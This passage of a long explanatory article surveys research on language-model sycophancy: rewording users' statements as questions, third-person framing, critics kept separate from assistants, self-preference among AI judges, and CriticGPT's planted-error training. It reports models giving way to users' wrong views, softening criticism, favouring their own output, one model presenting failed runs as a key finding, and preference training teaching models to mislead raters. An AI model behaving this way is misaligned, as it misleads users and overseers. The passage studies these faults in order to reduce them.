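- "They believe this proof is sound" credits the same claim to somebody else.
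- "This proof is sound" asserts the claim without naming anyone who holds it.
- "Is this proof sound?" raises the claim without asserting it.

A system can convert the first form into any of the others with one short rewriting step, or with a one-line prompt instruction to rephrase the message before answering. Unlike blinding, this doesn't require redacting the document.

### Turning statements into questions

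The main test of question conversion is in *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers started with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether it is better to end a failing relationship quickly. They had a model turn each question into ten statements. Two were bare assertions, one affirming the claim and one denying it. The other eight covered every combination of belief or conviction ("believe", "am convinced"), first or third person ("I", "the user"), and affirming or denying. This factorial design lets the researchers estimate the effect of each factor separately.

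GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 graded every reply from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and three similar faults. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. Sycophancy was still mostly mild, with a median score of 1 across the experiments.

Dubois and colleagues report the separate effects as log-odds, converted here to multipliers on the odds of a higher sycophancy score. Moving from a bare assertion to a stated belief multiplied the odds by about 2.4, and moving from belief to conviction multiplied them by a further 1.1. Saying "I" instead of "the user" multiplied them by about 1.25. The team concludes that sycophancy rises with the user's certainty, but only the small step from belief to conviction isolates certainty. "Pineapple is an acceptable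 topping" is no less certain than "I believe that it is". The second sentence adds a person who might mind being contradicted, which may explain most of the larger step.

The team then tested turning statements into questions as a remedy. In the one-step version, the model rephrased the user's statement as a question and answered that. In the two-step version, a separate model wrote the question and passed on only the question. The table converts the published estimates into odds.

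| Treatment of the user's statement | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to no treatment |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 |
| Instruction to respond "without being sycophantic" | 0.54 |
| One-step conversion to a question | 0.38 |
| Two-step conversion to a question | 0.19 |

Both conversions worked better than the instruction. The two-step version probably did better because the answering model wasn't given the original statement, which is close to a simple form of blinding. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a much weaker effect, cutting the odds to 0.79, whereas the instruction cut them to 0.50 on the same first-person statements.

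Part of the gap between questions and statements may come from the grading. A reply can't agree excessively with an opinion nobody has stated, so graders have less to mark down when the prompt is a plain question, even if the model's judgement is unchanged. Dubois and colleagues also did not test whether replies to the converted prompts were more accurate, and they chose questions with no correct answer.

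### First person, third person and claimed expertise

Factual questions let researchers check accuracy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small open models multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, each preceded by a user's wrong opinion. When the user said only "I believe the right answer is B", the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

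In other versions, the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. This changed the rate of agreement by less than 5 percentage points in six of the models and by 7 in the other. A third set of prompts credited the opinion and the expertise to somebody else, and agreement fell in all 21 comparisons, by between 5 and 26 points. These are the rates for the four models that had been trained to follow instructions:

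| Model | "I", beginner | "I", expert | Someone else, beginner | Someone else, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |

The last two columns show that all four models followed an expert more than a beginner when the opinion belonged to someone else, as a sensible reader would, but made no such distinction when the opinion was the user's own. This suggests that models do not always ignore expertise, contrary to what Wang and colleagues conclude. Besides weakening an opinion's influence, third-person wording also seems to make that influence depend more on whether the source is credible.

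Correct answers replaced only part of the lost agreement. Switching to the third person cut Llama's agreement with the beginner's opinion by 25 points, while correct answers rose by 15 points and wrong answers that nobody had suggested rose by 10.

Wang and colleagues looked inside two of the models to see where the opinion takes effect. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which revises an internal representation of the text. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. In Llama, prompts with and without the user's opinion gave similar results through the early layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the model began to favor the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's wrong answer when it did. The opinion seems to prevent the model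 from ever settling on the correct answer, rather than changing its answer after it has done so.

The same internal evidence fits the results on expertise. At a late layer, the representations of first-person beginners, intermediates and experts pointed in nearly the same direction, with similarities of 0.90 or more on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. First-person and third-person experts had a similarity of −0.04. The team also copied late-layer activity from runs without an opinion into runs with one, which made Llama much less sycophantic. But they copied Llama's last layer, just before the output, so a large effect was almost guaranteed and doesn't show where in the model the opinion began to influence the answer.

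The two studies used different kinds of third person, which may be why their results differ so much in size. Dubois and colleagues wrote "the user believes", which still identified the opinion as the user's. Wang and colleagues attributed the opinion to someone else. Doing this to a real user's message would misreport who holds the opinion, and the model could still infer that it was the user's if the rest of the message was in the first person.

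Crediting an opinion to someone else can also give it more weight. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on 42,000 factual questions, with the user's suggested answer worded in 21 ways. When X was wrong, "An expert in this area said the answer is X" lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than the plain "I think the answer is X" did. Users' claims to be experts themselves again made little difference, as did pressure such as "Do not let me down with a wrong answer".

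The wording that reduced accuracy most, from 57% to 28%, was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" Seo and colleagues note that this may change the task, since a model could read the second sentence as a request to repeat the first. The least persuasive wording, "I am not very sure that the answer is X", reduced the influence of correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Rewording a request to make a model more independent of its user can therefore reduce accuracy when the user is right.

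### Nudging the model in both directions

*SWAY*, the log-ratio score from the first section, avoids the grading problem in *Ask Don't Tell* because it checks only whether the verdict changes between opposite nudges. Bhalla and Gligorić took 500 items from each of three sources: the Reddit conflicts, debate questions, and pairs of answers from which the model had to choose the better one. Before asking for a one-word verdict, they inserted a nudge such as "It's certainly A" or its opposite, "It's certainly not A". The nudges were plain statements, statements ending in a tag such as "isn't it?", commands ("Consider that it's certainly A") and leading questions ("Isn't it certainly A?"), each at three levels of certainty.

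The published scores use logarithms to base 10. A model that adopts a position twice as often when the user leans towards it scores 0.30, and one that does so ten times as often scores 1. These are the averages over all twelve kinds of nudge:

| Model | Reddit conflicts | Better of two answers | Debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.52 | 1.35 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
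| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The score is a ratio, so it becomes very large when one share is close to zero, and Bhalla and Gligorić add a millionth to each share to keep it finite. Mistral scored 5.97 for "Consider that it's certainly A". The formula gives that figure if the model chose A about 93% of the time under this nudge and never under the opposite one. Adding a hundredth instead would have given about 2, so Mistral's average of 1.35 partly depends on an arbitrary constant.

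The score also depends on which position is used to calculate it. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time when users lean towards yes and 40% when they lean towards no. Its score for "yes" is 0.30. The same model answers "no" 60% of the time when users lean towards no and 20% when they lean towards yes, so its score for "no" is 0.48.

Leading questions still biased the models, though usually less than statements did. On debate questions, "Isn't it certainly the case?" pushed Llama, Mistral and Gemma towards the user's position and all three Claude models away from it. Haiku's score was −0.97, meaning it said yes about nine times as often when the user leaned towards no as when the user leaned towards yes. Rewording a statement as a question does little good if the question still shows which answer the user expects.

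Bhalla and Gligorić also tested two remedies on the debate questions. An instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer helped some models, made Llama more sycophantic, and made Haiku and Opus overcorrect against the user. The other remedy, counterfactual prompting, showed the model ten worked examples with five steps each. The model had to:

1. note what the user suggests and give its own view;
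2. say what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite;
3. decide which side seems more plausible from general knowledge;
4. answer as if the user had assumed nothing;
5. give a final answer.

With these examples, Llama's score at medium certainty fell from about 1 to 0.07, and Opus scored 0.02 at high certainty. Gemma still scored 0.37 at high certainty, about half its original score. Haiku overcorrected, going from roughly zero to −0.24 at medium certainty. The examples may have encouraged this, because the view given in the first step contradicts the user in all ten, even though the final answer agrees with the user in five.

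The same debate examples also lowered most scores on the other two tasks, though Gemma became more sycophantic at medium certainty when choosing between answers. Sonnet still responded to real evidence for or against a claim, so the method hadn't just taught it to ignore whatever the user wrote. These results are better than those of the instructions in the previous section, which left GPT-4.1 biased in disputes. However, the models here only had to discount a one-line nudge, and the method makes them write out five steps for every verdict.

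### How far results depend on exact wording

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) measures how stable a model's verdict is when the user's situation stays the same and one sentence changes. Nine open models received eight versions of each prompt, including a neutral one, a confident one, a distressed one and one that asked for reassurance. The sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions on which a model's verdicts differ. Eight versions make 28 pairs, so a model that sides with the user in k versions scores k(8 − k)/28. One differing verdict out of eight gives 0.25, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.57. A model scores zero if it always sides with the user or if it never does.

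Asking for reassurance had the largest effect. It raised agreement with unsupported statements, such as a claim about a partner's motives, by 22.4 percentage points. In Reddit conflicts where the forum had blamed the poster, the models cleared the poster 15.3 points more often. Paraphrases of the request had similar effects. When an instruction to judge independently was added to the neutral version, the two rates fell by 19.6 and 4.2 points. Huang and colleagues did not combine this instruction with the request for reassurance, so these figures don't show whether it would cancel the request's effect.

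Newer models are also sensitive to wording, but not always in the direction *Ask Don't Tell* would predict. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about 20 personal choices such as what to name a cat. Nearly every model agreed more with the tentative "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the more confident "Luna is the better choice, right?" The average gap was 21 to 30 points, depending on how the rest of the prompt was worded. Part of this gap may come from the difference in meaning, because a model can accept that Luna might be the better name without accepting that it is.

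Parikh's results also show the limits of converting requests into questions. Adding "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question "Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models. A rewriter that converts only the last sentence of a message, and leaves in an earlier statement of the user's commitment, will therefore achieve very little.

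Even prompts that gave no sign of the user's preference produced different results. The models said yes 48% of the time to "Is Luna the better choice?", 31% when the prompt also named the alternative, and 71% to "Should I go with Luna?". Depending on which of these is used as the neutral baseline, "right?" can appear to lower agreement by 17 points or by only 1. The same problem affects tests in which the user challenges the model's answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the average effects of "Are you sure?" and "I don't think your answer is right" differ by 4 to 10 points. A difference of a few points between two remedies is therefore weak evidence that one works better if each was tried in a single wording.

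### Rewording a request to assess someone's work

None of these experiments asked a model to assess something the user had made. Wang et al. and Seo et al. used factual questions. The others mostly used advice, moral conflicts, debates and personal choices, where a smaller shift means more independence but can't show better accuracy. The closest was the choice between two answers in *SWAY*, but the user had written neither.

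A statement of authorship is also harder to reword than an opinion. "I believe this essay is good" can become "Is this essay good?", but "I wrote this essay" has no obvious question form because it makes no claim about quality. A rewriter can delete the sentence, which amounts to blinding, or credit the essay to someone else, which is false. Even after deletion, the model may still assume that the user wrote the essay.

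The rewriter can also change what the user asked. In Dubois and colleagues' published examples, it turned "Shorter hospital stays after major surgery do not lead to better overall recovery" into a question about whether they do. But it turned a claim that probiotics do not help into "Do probiotics not meaningfully reduce IBS symptoms for most people?", which still reveals the user's view and makes a bare "yes" ambiguous. When the user wants work assessed, the wording can bias the verdict in either direction. A user who asks "What is good about this proof?" presupposes merit, and one who asks "Where does this proof go wrong?" presupposes an error, which a model may then invent.

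A question that names both outcomes, such as "Is this proof valid or invalid?", avoids both assumptions. A system can also prompt the model twice, once with "Is this proof valid?" and once with "Does this proof contain an error?" If both answers are yes, at least one resulted from the wording, and the system shouldn't report either as a verdict. This method requires a second judging call, in addition to the short call that rewrites the request.

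Rewording a message can remove information that the reply should take into account. A user who writes "I'm convinced that stopping my medication is my own decision" may be about to stop taking it, and rewording this as a general question about patient autonomy would hide that from the model. Dubois and colleagues warn about this risk in medical and mental-health conversations. Using a separate judge, as with blinding, avoids the risk if the assistant that writes the reply sees the original message.

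## Separating the critic from the assistant

As well as blinding or rewording what a judging model reads, a designer can change which model does the judging. The assistant, the model that talks to the user, is badly placed to criticise the user's work because it has read everything the user said about the work, it may have helped write it, and its developer trained it to be helpful to the user. The designer can instead give the fault-finding to a critic, a model asked to find and describe specific faults in a piece of content, and have the assistant pass on the findings.

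### Three degrees of separation

The simplest critic is the same assistant in a new conversation. It sees nothing from the first conversation, including the user's hopes and objections and the assistant's own earlier praise, unless someone copies them into its prompt. But its weights, the numbers set by training, are the same, so it has the same gaps in its knowledge, the same taste and the same learned tendency to agree with whoever it takes to be the author.

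A developer can go further by taking a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, and training one copy to chat and another to find faults. This keeps the critic from learning the assistant's conversational habits only if their training diverges early enough. In the small open models discussed in the first section, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. A critic made from a finished assistant would probably start out sycophantic and have to unlearn the habit. Because both copies learned from the same text, they can also share misconceptions that are common in it.

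A critic from another developer shares neither weights nor training recipe with the assistant, so its mistakes should overlap less with the assistant's. Some overlap will remain because developers train on much of the same internet text and sometimes on the output of one another's models. Using such a critic also sends the user's work to a second company, and the critic's behaviour can change whenever that company updates its model.

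The overlap between a critic's errors and the assistant's can matter more than the critic's general skill. Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in 20 of every 100 answers. A critic that misses one in five mistakes, regardless of their source, lets 4 through. A copy of the assistant might be equally good at checking other work but miss four in five of the assistant's mistakes, letting 16 through, because whatever caused those mistakes also affects the copy's review.

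Evidence is mixed on how much a new context helps by itself. One experiment used drafts that broke an instruction and edits that fixed them, both confirmed by a checking program. Models from four families rejected these edits about as often when they had written the draft as when they saw it for the first time. The difference, 5.1 percentage points over 85 comparisons, was within the margin of error.

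In another experiment, models rated code in the same turn that contained it. A correct program had a 99% chance of scoring above an incorrect one when the code came from elsewhere, but an 89% chance when the model had just written it. Moving the rating to a new context would probably recover only part of that loss, since the model would still be rating its own work.

### The same argument as a rebuttal and as a comparison

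Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested more directly what happens when a model leaves the conversation. They took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections, covering everyday common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and had eight models answer them with their reasoning written out. They then looked for questions on which two models disagreed. Each model met the other's full reasoning in two ways:

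- As a rebuttal, the reasoning arrived as the user's next message, and the model had to give a final answer.
- As a comparison, the model saw the question, its own earlier answer and the competing one together in a single prompt, and had to pick the more accurate.

The competing arguments were other models' real attempts at the question, so none of the wrong ones had been written to deceive. Kim and Khashabi chose the pairs so that the model's first answer was correct in about half of them. Whenever it was wrong, the competing answer was right.

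This allows two separate measurements. F_c is the share of correct first answers that the model abandons for the competing answer, and F_i is the share of incorrect ones. A good judge has a low F_c and a high F_i, and the net correction rate is the difference:

net correction rate = F_i − F_c.

The net correction rate is zero for a model that gives way to every challenge (100% on both measures) and for one that never gives way (0% on both). In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the rebuttal and the second is for the comparison.

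| Model | Correct answers abandoned (%) | Wrong answers abandoned (%) | Net correction rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5 → 22.3 | 45.6 → 41.1 | 18.1 → 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5 → 13.4 | 49.0 → 39.7 | 25.5 → 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8 → 16.3 | 48.1 → 39.7 | 27.3 → 23.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5 → 56.1 | 80.3 → 73.6 | 13.8 → 17.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8 → 35.7 | 46.6 → 54.5 | 19.8 → 18.8 |
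| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3 → 43.4 | 91.6 → 69.7 | 11.3 → 26.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6 → 25.7 | 80.6 → 55.6 | 31.0 → 29.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7 → 35.5 | 89.1 → 71.3 | 22.4 → 35.8 |
| Average | 45.2 → 31.1 | 66.4 → 55.7 | 21.1 → 24.6 |

When the models judged the opposing argument in a comparison instead of receiving it as a user's rebuttal, they were much less likely to give up a correct answer, but they also kept more of their wrong ones. In 200 disagreements where the model starts out right in 100, the average rates would leave about 121 correct answers after a rebuttal and 125 after a comparison. That small gain comes from Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, which accepted most rebuttals. The other six models gained nothing on average. Unlike the models overall, GPT-4o mini changed its answer more often as a judge than in conversation.

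The even split between right and wrong first answers also affects the result. If an assistant were right in 80 of every 100 disagreements with its users, the same average rates would leave about 57 correct answers after rebuttals and 66 after comparisons. The two formats would do equally well if the assistant were right in about 43% of disagreements, and rebuttals would do better with experts who are usually right when they object. Separation therefore protects a good assistant from mistaken users, but can reduce accuracy when the users know more than it does.

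One of the two answers in the comparison was always the judge's own, so the judge may have kept some answers because of a preference for its own work. Giving the same pairs to a critic from another developer would have shown how much this preference affected the results.

The phrasing of the user's objection also mattered. A request to assess "Answer: C", without reasoning, changed the models' answers 24.1% of the time. The sentence "The answer should be C" changed them 84.5% of the time, more than the 56.1% for a full page of argument. It had one of the lowest net correction rates, at 17.1 points, because the models abandoned 75.7% of their correct answers along with 92.9% of their wrong ones. The models may have read the sentence as a correction from somebody with the answer key, or as an instruction. Either reading would be harmless in a quiz, but users could also phrase an opinion of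 their own essay this way, as in "this should be an A".

The models responded to the quality of an argument. Kim and Khashabi used Gemini 2.5 Flash to score, on a 25-point scale, both sides of 319 of the disagreements. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the original reasoning when a model had changed its answer, and 2.58 points lower when it had kept its answer. Users can't easily tell from the reply whether a model was persuaded or just gave in to pressure, because the models seldom apologised and instead reworked or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the new answer.

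Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model open a new session and ask it to evaluate the disagreement. This seems sound for factual disputes, but they tested only questions with a single correct option, on models from 2024 and 2025. It is uncertain how large the effect would be with today's models, or when the model is judging an essay the user has written.

### The delivery problem

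A critic helps the user only if its findings reach them. The assistant usually writes the reply, and its context still includes whose work is being judged and how that person feels about it. It can therefore soften the critic's independent verdict when passing it on.

Suppose a critic reports that a student's proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, so the theorem doesn't follow. The assistant writes that the proof is elegant and that one division near the end could be tidied up. Each of these statements is defensible, but the student can't tell from them that the proof is broken, and hands it in.

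A fault may not reach the user because the critic misses it or because the assistant doesn't pass it on clearly. If a critic finds 80% of the real faults (its recall) and the assistant clearly passes on 70% of those, the user learns of 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the faults. Raising the critic's recall to 90% would increase that to 63%, while having the assistant clearly pass on everything the critic finds would instead increase it to 80%.

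The Reddit experiment by Li and colleagues is the closest evidence on how much criticism an assistant might leave out. Every model in it withheld more than a quarter of its critical verdicts once the narrator became the user. In one published example, a juror recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. The model called this highly unethical when the story was a stranger's, but when the juror was the user, it suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When the background instructions added that the user had been feeling sad, it called some satisfaction at the outcome understandable.

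Li and colleagues ran the same comparison on 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, where the models could agree, partly agree, disagree or take no position. When addressing the user, Llama 3.3 turned 46.8% of its disagreements into partial agreement and 39.5% of its partial agreements into full agreement. GPT-5 stopped taking a position in 23.5% of the cases where it had partly agreed and 17.6% of those where it had disagreed. The models rarely or never switched from disagreement to full agreement.

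On these posts, emotional context mostly made the models more likely to withhold judgement. When the background instructions mentioned that the user had been angry, GPT-4o took no position on an additional 63.2% of the opinions it had rejected, though there were only about 38 of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted little to such instructions, but when users described their distress in the conversation itself, the rate at which it withheld moral verdicts rose by 16 percentage points.

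These results probably exaggerate what would happen to a critic's report, because the user's version didn't ask for an evaluation and the model writing to the user hadn't seen its own verdict on the stranger. The experiment measures how much criticism a model volunteers, which may differ from what it does when given a list of faults.

An assistant that must relay the critic's verdict faithfully is likely to do better than one that can weigh it against its own opinion. GPT-4.1 was able to weigh blinded verdicts this way, and it accepted them selectively.

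Designers have several ways to limit the damage:

- **Show the critic's text verbatim.** Nothing gets lost, but the user may receive a blunt list written for specialists. The assistant can also undercut it with a remark such as "that reviewer is very strict".
- **Copy only the verdict and the serious faults.** A program inserts these word for word, and the assistant explains them. This leaves room for tact, but the critic has to mark correctly which faults are serious.
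- **Check the reply before sending it.** Another model compares the reply with the critic's report. It has to look for omissions and weakened wording as well as contradictions, because softening often takes the form of silence. This adds a call, and the checker can miss things too.
- **Let the critic write to the user.** The critic knows the reader's level but not the reader's hopes. This removes the relay altogether, along with anything useful that the assistant knew about the user.

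Li and colleagues suggest a fifth approach, training models to keep an empathetic tone separate from the position they take, but they didn't test it. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing verbatim delivery of a critic's report with an assistant's paraphrase either. Researchers could do this fairly simply by giving an assistant the same report twice, once with the user as the author of the work and once with a stranger, and counting the serious faults that remain at full strength in each reply. Until someone runs this test, copying the serious faults word for word and letting the assistant explain them looks like the best default, because it doesn't rely on the assistant to avoid softening them.

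### Self-preference

A critic that knows nothing about the user can still be biased towards the work. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by related models. It differs from approval-driven bias because it doesn't depend on what the user hopes to hear, but the two can push a verdict in the same direction. For example, a user who has the assistant polish a cover letter and then asks whether the letter is any good wants to hear yes, and self-preference will incline a critic from the same model family to say so.

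Measuring self-preference is harder than it looks, because a model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order. For each answer, the bias is

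D = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from its own model).

First place counts as 1, so a positive D means the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. If the others rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, D is 2. D averaged 1.22, and all eight models favoured their own answers.

| Judge | Bias towards own answers (places) | Own answers' score minus other judges' score (0–5 scale) | Competing answers ranked below its own |
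|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last two columns show how simpler measures mislead. Qwen 3.5 ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, but still below most of the competition, so it appears not to favor them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did, yet gave them lower scores, presumably because it scores all answers harshly and its own slightly less so.

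The main measure also has limits. Opus's 0.97 is almost as high as it could be, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second. The average of 1.22 slightly overstates how far a judge promotes its own answer, because each of the other judges promotes its own and pushes all other answers down. If all eight judges behaved alike, the true promotion would be about 1.07 places. Physicians hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the rankings show that the judges disagree in a systematic direction but not which judges are right.

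The bias was smaller in simulated consultations between a model and a patient, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and didn't clearly change with the length of the conversation. Giving the judges a list of criteria also made little difference. The bias varied much more with the judging model than with the medical specialty. Across specialties, the average bias ranged only from 0.91 places in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine.

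For a designer choosing a critic, the important question is whether a sibling model would be less biased. Ansari and colleagues report that a family's two judges placed the family's two answers 1.27 places higher than outsiders did, and caution that this average includes each model judging itself. The two published averages can be combined to separate the parts, assuming that the family figure weights both judges equally. Let a be how much higher a model places its own answer than judges from other families do, and s the same for its sibling's answer. The sibling is one of the seven other judges in the first average, so

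a − s/7 = 1.22 and (a + s)/2 = 1.27.

The solution is a ≈ 1.4 and s ≈ 1.2, so having Sonnet criticise Opus's work would, on average, remove only about a sixth of Opus's bias towards itself.

Other evidence for family preference is weaker. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that can handle images and found that all of them favoured their own output. In nine of the 12 pairings where one Qwen model judged another, the judge also favoured the other's output. If each pairing were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would do so about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive at most.

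*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found almost no self-preference. It compared judges' scores for answers from three models with scores from humans and from judges in other model families. The remaining self-preference in each family was within 0.035 standard deviations of zero. Self-preference is common, but designers should measure it for their particular judge and task.

### What causes it

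Hiding which model wrote each answer does not reduce a judge's bias towards its own text. Ansari and colleagues tested this on 200 of the questions by labelling every answer with the model that had written it. The average bias fell from 1.24 places without names to 1.15 with them, so the judges may even have restrained themselves slightly when they could see which answer was theirs.

*The Quiet Bundling* supports the same conclusion. Its researchers gave Claude and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned author labels. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher marks to code labelled with its own company's name, and both gave slightly higher marks to code labelled as human. Labels can still affect marks when the content provides little basis for judgement, as with the lists of story ingredients in the section on blinding.

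A model might also recognise its own writing without a label. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* tested this on summaries of news articles. GPT-4 and other models could tell their own summaries from those of people and other models, and they preferred their own. To find out whether recognition caused the preference, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model to be better or worse at recognising their own text, and measured how their preferences changed.

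A judge may not need to recognise its own work to favour it, though. Ansari and colleagues point to earlier findings that judges give higher ratings than people do to low-perplexity text, which the judging model can easily predict. A model's own output is usually easy for it to predict, so a judge that mistakes fluency for quality would favour its own work. It would also favour a user's essay more after the assistant had rewritten it. This explanation fits the naming experiment better than recognition does, because the style is the same with or without a label.

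More capable models aren't reliably fairer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater ability didn't reduce self-preference and sometimes came with more of it. The medical rankings show no clear relation between ability and bias either. The two GPT models were the most biased, but the other judges ranked neither of them at the top.

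### Critics from another developer

Self-preference does more harm when the work the critic favours is poor. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tested six current models on real tasks from Epoch's operations, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A critic that favoured such work because a related model had produced it would be approving work below that standard.

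In an earlier round of those tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra made the kind of mistake a critic would need to catch. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second copy of Astra might catch the setup error, but it might equally accept the same interpretation.

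Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families. If one of eight equally weighted judges favours an answer by 1.22 places, the answer's average rank moves by only about 0.15. Excluding the model that wrote the text, and others from its family, removes their preference instead of diluting it. This is practical only when the system knows which model wrote or edited the text, and it often doesn't because users paste in drafts that another assistant has already improved.

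A panel also can't remove a preference that all its members share. Across the eight medical judges, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places. Longer answers may have been more complete, but if the judges prefer length itself, adding more judges like them won't help. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even when they come from different developers.

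In *Publish or Perish*, Maynard (2026) describes what this can look like to a user. He had Claude Fable 5 write an academic paper building on his own research, found the prose mechanical, and edited it line by line. Fable judged his version much worse, as did a series of other AI models he consulted. This is a single case, and his edit may have been worse. But the agreement of several AI critics wouldn't settle this, because they may all have been trained to favour the same kind of prose. On style, a designer who wants an independent check on the critics needs some human readers who don't know which version the user wrote.

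## CriticGPT and training on deliberately inserted errors

Human raters can be fooled too, which is a problem when a critic is trained on their ratings. Suppose a rater compares two critiques of a 60-line program. One correctly identifies a loop that skips the last record. The other contains three confident remarks about running two copies of the program at once, none of which applies. A rater who hasn't noticed the skipped record, and would need half an hour to check the other remarks, may well prefer the critique that sounds more expert. If enough raters do this, preference training will teach the critic to sound expert whether or not it is right. The critic could also learn to leave out faults in code that raters wrongly believe is correct.

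OpenAI tried to prevent this in 2024 by having the raters plant a bug in each program before they compared critiques of it. Each rater then knew at least one bug that a good critique should mention. The resulting critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that looked for mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

### Ratings without the means to check

A much-cited experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* seems to show approval diverging from correctness in this way. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied preference training to small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After the training, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, although it was barely more correct. They also accepted wrong answers 24 points more often and wrong programs 18 points more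 often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious faults in the set-up. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the opening, which left about 87% of the questions unanswerable. When the team gave both the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full text again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

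The team accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubts that the original experiment shows how strong it is. They repeated only one of its three settings and left out the human judges. Still, their result suggests that the outcome of preference training depends heavily on what the rater can check, because a reward model without access to the story can reward an answer only for sounding right.

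### Planted flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a predecessor to CriticGPT, trained models at OpenAI to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. The models learned by imitating human-written critiques rather than from ratings. Raters who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more faults than raters working alone.

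That increase could have been misleading, because people who read a list of plausible criticisms may accept wrong ones. So the team also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record the flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The people who planted the flaws also judged whether the raters' other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

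In 2022, OpenAI used planted flaws only for testing, and the task was fairly easy for people. Its models were better at detecting that a summary was flawed than at identifying what was wrong with it, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that the models detected some problems that they couldn't or didn't put into words.

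### How OpenAI trained the critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted errors in the training itself. Their contractors came from the same pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. For most of the data, the procedure had five steps.
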